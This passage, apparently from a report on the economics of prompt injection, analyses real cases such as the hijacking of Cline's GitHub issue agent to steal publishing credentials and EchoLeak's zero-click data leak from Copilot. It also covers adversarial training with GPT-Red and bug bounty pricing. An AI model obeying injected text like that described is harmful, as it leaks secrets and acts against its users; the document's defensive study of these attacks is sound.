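A real case from early 2026 shows more clearly what an attacker needs. Cline makes an open-source AI coding assistant and develops it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. In December 2025 the company set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer these reports, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone with a free account could post one, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that an injection in an issue's title could lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software, as he describes in *Clinejection* (2026).

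| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts the agent to work |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 27 January | An unknown attacker posts an issue that hijacks the agent |
| 9 February | Khan goes public; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes, but deletes the wrong credential |
| 10–11 February | An anonymous message tells Khan that stolen credentials still work; Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
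| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool; Cline replaces it about eight hours later |

Cline's public code showed the agent's model, instructions and tools, so anyone could build a copy and practise attacks on it. Khan did, and his injection worked in every attempt. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in Gray Swan's contest, where only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. But contestants had to hide the attack from the user, and Khan did not have to. Cline's software also put the issue title among the agent's instructions without marking it as a stranger's text. A mistake in setting up an agent can therefore cancel much of the protection its model provides.

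The attacker probably didn't pay to search for a working injection. Bargury (2026) concludes in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that the attacker copied tests Khan had left in a public repository. Free software already existed for much of the work that followed, and Cline paid for running the agent through its Anthropic account. The attacker still needed some skill and some hours of work, but probably very little money.

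The gain was also nothing, as far as anyone knows. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' machines without asking. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people downloaded it about 4,000 times and that the attacker's aims are unclear. Bargury thinks a bug hunter was probably demonstrating the flaw. At the old price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines, access to 4,000 would have sold for $400 to $720. Programmers' machines are probably worth more, because they often hold passwords and unpublished code. The flaw had also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had 5 million installs by the company's count, so a criminal who acted before 9 February could have reached far more people.

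Users and Cline bore the losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data, but users still had to check for the unwanted program and remove it. If each of the 4,000 downloads took someone ten minutes to deal with, at $50 an hour, the total cost would be about $33,000. This estimate is probably too high, since automated systems account for some downloads, but it shows how an attack that earns nothing can still be expensive for its victims. Cline also had to audit seven weeks of releases and replace its credentials, and it lost the use of the agent it had removed.

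According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), nobody dealt with Khan's report in the 39 days before he went public. Once Cline responded, the first repair took half an hour. However, Cline deleted the wrong credential, so the stolen one kept working for another eight days. The repair was complete 47 days after the first report, and the attacker took every important step in the second half of that period.

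### What people have found on the web

In April 2026 Google published a survey of injections on public web pages. It used Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software first looked for phrases typical of injections, then Gemini judged whether each was out of place on its page, and then people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because researchers and bloggers often quote injections when they write about them.

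Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, or to keep AI agents away. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business over its competitors, which is the broker's scheme. A few of these seemed to come from automated marketing software. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the marketing injections. Some pages carried commands to delete a visitor's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

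The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year, although from what seems to be a low base. The survey leaves out most social media and can't cover emails or private documents, where an attacker after a company's data would be more likely to put an injection. It also counts attempts, so it doesn't show whether any worked.

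Other reports suggest growing interest. In the same week, researchers at the security company Forcepoint published further evidence of injections on real websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. They presumably expect to use the tools repeatedly or sell them, but that doesn't show whether the attacks make money.

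### Why many possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley wrote *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* in 2011 to explain why ordinary internet users suffered so little harm. Most people ignored most security advice, yet the estimates available then suggested that fewer than 5% had an account hijacked each year. The explanation they offer is that a criminal who attacks a crowd has to make a profit on the crowd as a whole. Their condition resembles the one for the broker, with one addition:

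> (1 − s) × N × (average of p × V) > total cost of attacking N people

Here *s* is the chance that a third party, such as a bank, stops the fraud after the victim has fallen for it. The other letters have the same meanings as in the broker example (the number of targets, the chance of success and the gain from a success), but *p* and *V* can now vary from person to person.

They also put numbers on the example of the dog's name. Suppose that 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as a password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. If that customer has $100 and 100 criminals have the same idea, each criminal can expect to earn $1 for every million customers attacked, which wouldn't cover the cost of the search.

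Careless people are therefore safe as long as not too many others are careless in the same way. Even a profitable attack may not happen if criminals have another that pays better. Prompt injection, for instance, competes with phishing, in which criminals trick people directly. Like the broker's arithmetic, the argument covers only attackers who want money, and it also assumes that they don't care whose money they take.

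### Does the explanation fit AI agents?

Google found few serious attempts at theft among injections on the web, possibly because injections are hard to make money from. The cost of finding one can't be the main reason, since it is often only a few dollars. Most of the injections with a commercial purpose were advertisements. Money is easiest to collect through advertising because the site owner already controls the page, customers pay in the usual way, and banks have no reason to reverse the payment.

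But criminals may just be slow to adopt these attacks. Until recently, few agents could do much that was useful to a thief, and Google notes that even hijacked ones often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. If criminals are only now catching up, attacks will increase even if the profit per attack stays the same. The 32% rise is compatible with both explanations, and also with a third, that the profitable attacks are happening in emails and private documents, which the survey doesn't cover.

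Cline's case fits the theory less well. The attacker didn't have to try thousands of companies to find a vulnerable one, because Cline's settings were public. Targeted attacks normally cost too much per victim to be common, but here the targeting was nearly free, and one victim gave access to thousands of others. The case doesn't refute the theory, which wasn't meant to cover attackers who pick out one company. But a company whose agent holds valuable credentials can't count on attackers overlooking it among many other companies. Still, the attacker apparently had access for up to three weeks and isn't known to have made any money from it.

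The economics that protect people now may not last, mainly because agents are becoming more capable. An agent that can pay bills is worth more to a thief than one that summarises web pages, so *V* rises. Google expects more attacks for this reason and because criminals are using AI to automate their own work.

Automation weakens Florêncio and Herley's assumption that it is impractical for a criminal to read through a thousand hijacked accounts looking for clues to the owners' banks. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000 for each account would cost 20 cents, so a model that didn't refuse could go through a thousand accounts for about $200. A hijacked agent might also do the reading at the victim's expense. Many attacks that used to fail because each victim took too much work may now be worth trying.

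But the theory also includes two limits on attackers' profits. If agents become more lucrative targets, more criminals will attack them and have to share the proceeds. A bank that reverses a fraudulent payment also takes away the thief's gain, however capable the agent was.

We can't tell from the small number of attacks how close they are to becoming profitable. The broker spends $800 to get 200 enquiries, so the scheme breaks even at $4 per enquiry. No sensible broker would try it if an enquiry were worth slightly less than that, though all of them might if it were worth slightly more. A survey would find equally few injected listings whether an enquiry were worth $3.90 or 39 cents, but at $3.90 a small improvement in what agents can do would be enough to start the attacks.

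## What does it cost to patch or harden an agent?

The value of a repair depends on how soon it arrives and how much of the attacker's work it destroys. In the invented example, the broker recovers the $300 spent on the injection after 6,000 tenants' agents have opened the listing, which takes 30 days at 200 openings a day. If a company blocks the injection before then, the broker loses money, as long as the next injection also costs $300. If a $30 rewording is enough to get past the block, the broker recovers that money after 600 openings, so the company has only three days to respond.

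### Code, filters and models

Defenders can make the repair in three places.

| Repair | What the defender pays | How soon it works | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a route in the application's code | Programmers' time, plus any feature that the change removes | From half an hour to about four months in two well-documented cases | Every injection that needs that route, in one application |
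| Updating a filter | Staff time for each update, on top of running the filter | Quickly, though companies rarely publish times | Injections like those the filter has learned, wherever the filter runs |
| Retraining the model | A large sum for each model version | Usually with the next version, weeks or months later | A share of all injections, wherever the model runs |

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) separates defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail from defences that only make it less likely to succeed. Filters and retraining are of the second kind. Code can provide a guarantee, for example by blocking an application's connections to unknown websites so that no injection can make it send data to one.

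A code change can only block an attack that relies on something the agent doesn't need to do. The broker's injection makes the agent recommend a flat, which is its job, so no code change can block it without making the agent useless. The company has to rely on its filter and its model against the broker.

A patch for an ordinary software flaw, such as one that allows SQL injection, corrects the faulty code and stops every attack that relied on it, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Prompt injection doesn't depend on a faulty line of code. The agent obeyed the broker because its model tends to follow instructions that seem relevant. Training a filter to recognise the broker's text doesn't change that tendency, so the broker can make the same request in other words.

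Ordinary patches can be incomplete too. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. Its developers added a check at two points where the software loads tools but missed an equivalent third, which later needed its own entry in the public catalogue of flaws. Still, a programmer can list every point where a program loads tools and check each one, whereas nobody can list every sentence that might make a model do what an attacker wants.

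Patching a flaw in code can be cheap. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined 2,888 flaws in open-source AI software and found just 41 that an attacker could exploit only by involving a language model. They asked AI coding agents to repair those flaws, at a cost of $0.07 to $10.11 per fix. The agents did worse on them than on ordinary flaws, and on average 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. So a patch may cost only a few dollars to write, but someone still has to check that it stops the attack without breaking the product. The coding agents ran on models that are now well behind the frontier, so current ones would probably do better.

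*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of ready-made injection against Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with and without a filter called PromptGuard. Without the filter, the five kinds worked in 25% to 46% of test scenarios. The filter stopped almost every injection of three kinds, but it only reduced the success rates of the other two from 27% to 20% and from 42% to 31%. An update could train the filter to catch the kinds it misses, and Microsoft says it continually updates its own filter for this reason, but each update helps only until attackers find another kind.

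A filter can also stop an agent from completing some of its users' tasks. PromptGuard discards the whole document when it detects an injection, even if the agent needs the rest of the text. Under attack, the agent completed 26% of its users' tasks with the filter and 44% without it. Losing one of forty listings in a search for a flat hardly matters, but losing the one email that the user asked about matters a great deal.

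### EchoLeak, a patch from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by reading their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside the company could make Copilot leak confidential data without anyone clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The dates below come from Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, and a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*.

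| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw, and deploys a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory, and Aim publishes its research |

The advisory rated the flaw critical, as SecurityWeek reported, but customers did not have to install or change anything. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

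Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. Microsoft began removing some kinds of links and embedded images from outside messages before Copilot reads them, and it reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages at all in some situations. Users lose little when Microsoft removes links, but they lose more when Copilot ignores outside messages, because a customer's email may contain the answer an employee is looking for. Neither change makes the underlying model less likely to follow instructions in an email.

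The patch could still make most of an attacker's investment worthless. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that he and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot functions. At $50 an hour, three months of full-time work costs about $25,000 per researcher, whereas the searches for a working injection described earlier cost between $1 and $1,300. Much of that time presumably went into understanding how data could leave the product. Once Microsoft closed that route, a text that fooled the model was worth very little.

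Microsoft has not said what the repair cost. Gruss thought it took unusually long, and explained that the problem was new, so it took a while to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Part of that delay was a one-off, since the same teams should recognise the next report more quickly.

### How long do repairs usually take?

There seems to be no study of how long companies take to repair flaws in AI agents. EchoLeak took about four months to repair, and the flaw in Cline's agent took 47 days, although the first repair took only half an hour once Cline responded. Two cases can't establish a typical time, and people tend to write up the cases that went badly.

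The closest figures are for other kinds of software. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed the search for security flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. EchoLeak took only a little longer to fix. These medians are close to the 120 days the Initiative gives companies, which suggests that many companies take as long as they are allowed.

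Fixes are delayed further when users install the software themselves. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) looked at projects that use language models and depend on other people's code. When a fix came only after the flaw was public, it took a median of 25 days. Projects then took a median of 11 days to adopt a new version, and the slowest took 502. Attackers can be faster. According to *SoK*, among flaws that reached a list of known attacks within 90 days of publication, half did so within two to five days. Microsoft didn't have to wait for customers to update Copilot because it runs on Microsoft's servers, where one change protects every customer at once. Most popular agents depend on a model that runs on its developer's servers, so their users get filter updates and retrained models in the same way.

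### GPT-Red, or paying once for everyone

Retraining has the widest reach, and the largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, to write injections. It trained against a group of models that were learning to resist at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defending models earned one when they ignored the injection and finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods, which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from.

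The safety training took about as much computing as OpenAI uses to post-train a recent production model. (Post-training comes after a model has learned from a large body of text, and uses rewards to shape how it carries out tasks.) Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run, but they don't give its cost in dollars.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and tested the result in several ways.

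| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A re-creation of Gray Swan's contest | New injections, which GPT-Red adapted to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks and scenarios kept out of the training | Injections chosen partly for their strength | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| The original contest | Injections written by the human contestants | None succeeded |

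The last result is the least informative, because those injections were old and unchanging. The contest re-creation is a better test, because GPT-Red could try an injection, see what happened and revise it. OpenAI had also switched off its products' other safeguards. But the re-creation probably overstates GPT-5.6's resistance to attack. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

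Between 11% and nearly half of the attacks that the model had not seen in training still got through in tests. Wallace and colleagues made these tests hard on purpose by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks, testing it on the stronger half, and keeping all coding tasks out of the training. The results show that the training partly carries over to new situations.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine.

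The trial addresses one doubt about tests by showing that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system. However, a criminal would have to build the simulation without the owner's help. Collecting the gain was also unusually easy, since anyone in the office could have bought the item. The trial doesn't show how well hardening works, because Wallace and colleagues do not say that the machine ran on GPT-5.6.

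A developer can spread a cost like this over everyone who uses the model. If the whole project cost $20 million and 200 million people used the model (both figures are invented), it would cost 10 cents per person. Screening the forty listings in a single flat search also costs 10 cents, at the quarter of a cent per document assumed earlier, and the company has to pay that again for the next search. Retraining is therefore a bargain for a developer with many users, but for one with 10,000 users the same project would cost $2,000 per person. A small company is better off building on a large developer's model or using published training data, such as the injections from SecPO, whose computing cost roughly $10,000 by the earlier estimate.

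Developers have to pay for hardening again with each new model. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, over about six months. Developers can save some of the expense by reusing an existing attacker to train the next model, but a stronger model also needs a stronger attacker to learn from. Repairs also depend on the release schedule, so if someone finds a new kind of injection just after a release, users may have to rely on filters and code changes until the next version.

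### When more training examples gave less protection

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported an experiment in which training on a larger collection of injections often didn't give better protection.

One study used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran each tool against each model in 560 practice scenarios and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the scenarios and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the models on each collection in two ways, by having them imitate correct behaviour and by rewarding them for good results. They tested every retrained model on 40 new scenarios with three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks were adaptive, with about 250 tries per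 scenario.

The table shows the share of the 40 scenarios in which the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column covers a third tool, which the researchers built.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
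| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collections gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, the easiest way for it to earn more reward is to reword that trick. Both tools penalize repetition, but the penalty compares wording, so a tool can avoid it with superficial changes. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else.

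To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each injection, then reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. They scored how fully the list explained unfamiliar attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. Both tools kept producing injections but added few new techniques. PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for working injections that use a new technique, reached about 0.60.

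The evidence is weaker than the headline figures make it look. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 scenarios out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already broken them. A gap of eight scenarios is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. In the other three rows, PISmith's and RL-Hammer's results differ by only one or two scenarios. The experiment also compares retrained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's injections made a model easier to hijack than no training at all.

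It doesn't show that large collections are harmful, either, since PIPETTE's was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the best protection in every row. Variety seems to matter more than size, but He and colleagues note that the collections also differed in how the tools had sampled them. For a defender with a fixed budget, the number of successful attacks found in red-teaming is therefore a poor measure of what the money bought.

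Retraining can also make a model worse at its job. The original Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's injections, it completed only 15% or 16%, so some of its apparent security may have come from doing less. With PIPETTE's injections and a more elaborate training method, it completed 41%. Applying the full method to the larger Qwen3.6-27B cut the success rate of the better of the two adaptive attacks from 70% of scenarios to 5%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 94% to 93%.

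### Do repairs use up the supply of attacks?

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, asked whether finding and fixing security flaws in software makes it measurably safer. Bruce Schneier, who writes about security, later said the question was whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one leaves attackers with noticeably less to find if the program has few flaws, but makes little difference if it has a huge number.

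Suppose a model has *K* weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and the defender has fixed *D* of them.

> new search cost per success = old search cost / (1 − D/K)

If a broker's search for a weakness costs $200, a defender who fixes 50 of 100 weaknesses raises that cost to $400, but one who fixes 50 of 100,000 raises it only to $200.10.

Whether injections are dense or sparse depends on what we count. Individual texts are clearly dense, because anyone can reword a sentence in endless ways, so blocking one text is worth only what the rewording costs, which was $30 in the broker's case. The ways data can leave a particular application are much sparser, because programmers built each of them and can list them. That is why Microsoft's patch could add months of work for an attacker.

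Techniques lie somewhere in between, and they matter most for retraining. Some evidence suggests that there are few of them. In a test where attacks arrive in chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in one family that GPT-Red had discovered, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training on some of the attacks in that family would not have protected the model against the rest unless they shared a weakness. Wallace and colleagues note that another team independently found the same family at about the same time. That would be unlikely if there were thousands of equally good techniques. The models that He and colleagues hardened also resisted attacks when neither the attacks nor the tasks had appeared in training.

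Other evidence suggests that attack techniques are plentiful. The number of successful attacks in Gray Swan's contest grew almost linearly, with no sign that contestants were running out of techniques. During GPT-Red's training, the defending models repeatedly learned to resist a method, and GPT-Red repeatedly found another. PIPETTE kept finding new techniques after the other two tools had stopped, so those tools had been limited by their search methods, not by a lack of techniques to find. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) says that no model is completely immune and describes the aim of hardening as making attacks harder and more expensive.

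News reports of new flaws are only weak evidence for the dense reading. New features bring new flaws, so a steady flow of reports doesn't show that the old repairs achieved nothing. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another leak in the same product. According to The Next Web, researchers at Varonis had combined three bugs so that a single click could expose a user's emails, calendar and files. This leak was in Copilot's search feature and may have had little in common with EchoLeak. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. At least one of the attacks, on a browser extension for Claude, exploited an ordinary programming mistake that a code change can permanently fix.

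Both readings could be partly right if a few techniques are easy to find and many more are hard to find. Early fixes would then raise an attacker's costs a lot, and later ones would raise them less and less. OpenAI's results would fit this pattern, because GPT-Red's success rate per attempt in the re-creation of the contest fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards but has not reached zero.

Counting how often separate teams find the same injection technique would help to estimate how many techniques exist. If two teams each found 100 techniques and 50 were the same, the total would be around 200 (100 × 100 / 50), and a determined developer could hope to train against most of them. If only one were the same, the total would be around 10,000. Nobody seems to have published such a count for injections, although the method He and colleagues use to sort injections by technique would make one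 possible.

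## What do bug bounties pay, and what do the prices show?

Developers also pay outsiders to find injections before attackers do, through bug bounties and contests with a fixed prize pool. OpenAI advertises bounties of up to $172,000 but has mostly paid a few hundred dollars per report, while contests have paid a few dollars per successful injection. These prices are only a rough measure of how secure an agent is, because they reflect how much harm a flaw could do and how much work it takes to check reports, as well as how hard the flaw is to find.

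### What the programmes advertise

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for abuses that fall outside the usual definition of a security flaw, and kept its older security programme (OpenAI, 2026). Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' AI products, and 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists the prices.

The figures for Google and Microsoft are second-hand and less certain. They come from EC-Council University's *AI Bug Bounties*, which promotes a course for bug hunters, and from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two give different maximums for Google, perhaps because only one includes bonuses.

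| Programme | Advertised reward | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | $250 to $7,500 | The injection hijacks a victim's agent, which then does something harmful or leaks private data, at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks earn nothing. |
| OpenAI, security programme (November 2026) | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, $100,000 for an exceptional one, $172,000 with bonuses | The report describes an ordinary security flaw, such as access to data beyond a user's permissions. |
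| Google, AI products | Up to $20,000 or $30,000 | The attack causes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data. Jailbreaks and invented facts earn nothing. |
| Microsoft, Copilot | $250 to $30,000 | The flaw affects the security of Copilot, including some outside components that it relies on. |
| Anthropic | Up to $35,000 for jailbreaks | Participants need relevant experience and sign a confidentiality agreement. Reports of injections have gone to a separate security programme. |
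| 0DIN | $1,000 to $15,000 | The injection makes an application read, change or run something without permission. Jailbreaks come under a different heading. |

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the safety programme's rules, which also require that a flaw have a clear remedy and that researchers attack only their own test accounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that OpenAI sets rewards at its discretion, so a researcher who meets every condition still can't be sure how much it will pay.

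### What they have paid

OpenAI's security programme began in 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported soon after the launch that the average was $1,287.50 over 14 flaws. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one of $6,500 raised the average. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) increased the advertised maximum fivefold, to $100,000. A year later, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the programme had rewarded 417 flaws and that the average over the previous three months was $590.95, less than half the 2023 figure.

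The safety programme has paid for far fewer reports. Quinn counted two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500. The number later reached six, according to the forum essay, with a recent average of $250, the minimum reward. If the last four rewards were all $250, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total.

At $50 an hour, $250 pays for five hours of work. Aim Security's researchers spent about three months finding EchoLeak, which is roughly $25,000 of work each at that wage. Even Microsoft's top reward for a flaw in Copilot would not have covered two people's time. A security company can still profit from such work because a famous discovery brings in customers, but a freelancer who lives on rewards has more reason to look for flaws that take an afternoon to find.

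OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Actual payments should rise too, but by less if most valid reports still describe minor flaws.

### How companies set the price

Bounties depend more on the harm an attack can do than on its ingenuity. 0DIN pays up to $5,000 when an injection makes an application reveal data, up to $7,500 when it changes data and up to $15,000 when it runs commands. A crude injection can therefore earn the top rate if it gives the attacker control of a computer. According to the forum essay, Google also pays more for flaws in its most important products. Rewards for jailbreaks depend on harm too. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that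 works on all five of its test questions about biological risks, more than three times the safety programme's top reward for hijacking an agent.

Companies also have to allow for the cost of checking reports, good and bad.

> checking cost per valid report = cost of checking one report / share of reports that are valid

Suppose an engineer paid $50 an hour takes an hour to check each report. If one report in ten is valid, the company spends $500 on checking for each valid report, nearly as much as OpenAI's average reward in early 2026. If only one in 50 is valid, it spends $2,500, not including the reward.

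Language models have probably pushed many programmes in that direction, since anyone can now produce a convincing report in minutes without testing whether the flaw exists. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A private scheme raises the share of valid reports because the company chooses who takes part, but it can shut out an unknown researcher who has found a serious flaw. EC-Council University cites figures from HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, showing that valid reports of AI flaws have also grown, by 210%, and reports of prompt injection by 540%.

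Some of OpenAI's new bonuses in effect pay finders to do part of the checking. A well-documented report earns a multiple of the basic reward, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see how much damage it can do. A loyalty scheme also pays larger bonuses to finders who consistently send good reports, which should help OpenAI keep people whose work needs less scrutiny.

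Prices also depend on how many people can do the work. Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, says fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In 2024 most targets were chatbots, and the best performer on Gray Swan's platform was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for persuasion. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to understand its tools and put text where the agent will read it. Gray Swan is trying to bring in more people with beginners' challenges and training certificates. If that fails, companies will have to pay each finder more or rely more on automated attackers such as GPT-Red.

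### Why most injections earn nothing

An injection that only makes an agent say something odd usually earns no bounty. 0DIN requires an unauthorized action, and OpenAI requires a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information. Such an injection does show that a stranger can control the agent, but without these conditions a company would be offering to pay for something people can produce at will.

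The automated searches described earlier found injections against Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $6 each, including the cost of failed searches. If a company paid $250 for any injection that worked in a test, someone could spend $600 finding a hundred and ask for $25,000. The company would learn little from the hundredth, which might be a rewording of the first. Reports are harder to produce if the company requires harm in a real product, because the finder also has to get past the product's filters and find a tool that can do damage.

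Companies also want to pay for flaws they can fix. In 2023 OpenAI asked researchers to report model safety problems through a separate form, on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs with a direct fix, as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. The 2026 safety programme accepts prompt injections, but it still pays only for problems with a clear remedy. Engineers can close a route by which data leaves the product, but they learn nothing new from a report that shows only that the model can be fooled.

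These rules don't clearly cover the instruction that the broker plants in a flat listing. The injection reads no private files, changes no data and runs no commands, so it fits none of 0DIN's categories. OpenAI might pay for it if the finder could show material harm to tenants. Yet many of the commercial injections that Google found on public web pages were promotional, like this one. The published prices are therefore mostly for theft and sabotage, and we can learn little from them about the cost of the subtler manipulation that businesses are already attempting.

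### Three coding agents and no public warning

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft handled reports of nearly the same flaw in their AI agents. The researcher Aonan Guan had found that strangers could hijack the agents by posting text on GitHub, as someone did to Cline's agent. He could make each agent reveal secret keys, which give access to accounts and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded.

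| Agent | Reward | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 in November 2025 | Raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and updated the security section of its documentation |
| Copilot Agent, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub | $500 in March 2026 | First called the flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Undisclosed | Paid |

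None of the three published an advisory or requested an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, known as a CVE.

Anthropic's $100 payment is hard to reconcile with its own rating of the flaw, which was near the top of the scale. 0DIN offers at least $1,000 for an injection that makes an application disclose data it shouldn't, although its list of eligible products doesn't include these agents. The gap shows how much a price can depend on the buyer's policy. The prospect of $100 was presumably not why Guan spent two hours on the work, so we also can't infer the cost of an attack from a payment that a company decides on afterwards.

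Injections may warrant different treatment from ordinary flaws, because an advisory normally tells users which version is safe, and no version of an agent is completely safe from injection. The Next Web says that the industry has no established framework for disclosing such flaws. But Microsoft published an advisory and a CVE for EchoLeak, even though its customers had nothing to install. Users of the coding agents needed a warning more, because some had pinned their projects to a particular version and would keep running it until they chose to change.

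Those users bear most of the cost when a developer doesn't publish an advisory. Many companies run software that checks the versions they use against the public catalogue, and it can't flag a flaw that has no entry. Attackers don't need the catalogue, since they can read Guan's published findings. Writing an advisory might take an employee a day, or $400 at $50 an hour. A single customer who has to replace stolen keys and audit code for tampering, as Cline did after the attack on its agent, could easily spend more. A developer that stays silent saves the $400, avoids some embarrassment, and doesn't pay for the customer's cleanup.

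Secrecy also makes bounties less efficient, because a finder who can't see which flaws a company has already bought may spend weeks on one that someone else has reported.

### What companies buy through contests

Contests are better suited than bug bounties to buying prompt injections in bulk. The organisers build the agents, so they don't need to establish whether a flaw exists in some product, and their scoring rules define harm in advance. Because the prize pool is fixed, sponsors also know how much they will pay before the contest starts.

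Anthropic describes an example in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Gray Swan ran what the card calls a live bug bounty, in which experienced red-teamers competed for prizes for one week by attacking unnamed models in 11 new scenarios. The rates below are shares of attempts.

| Model | Attack success rate | Attempts per success |
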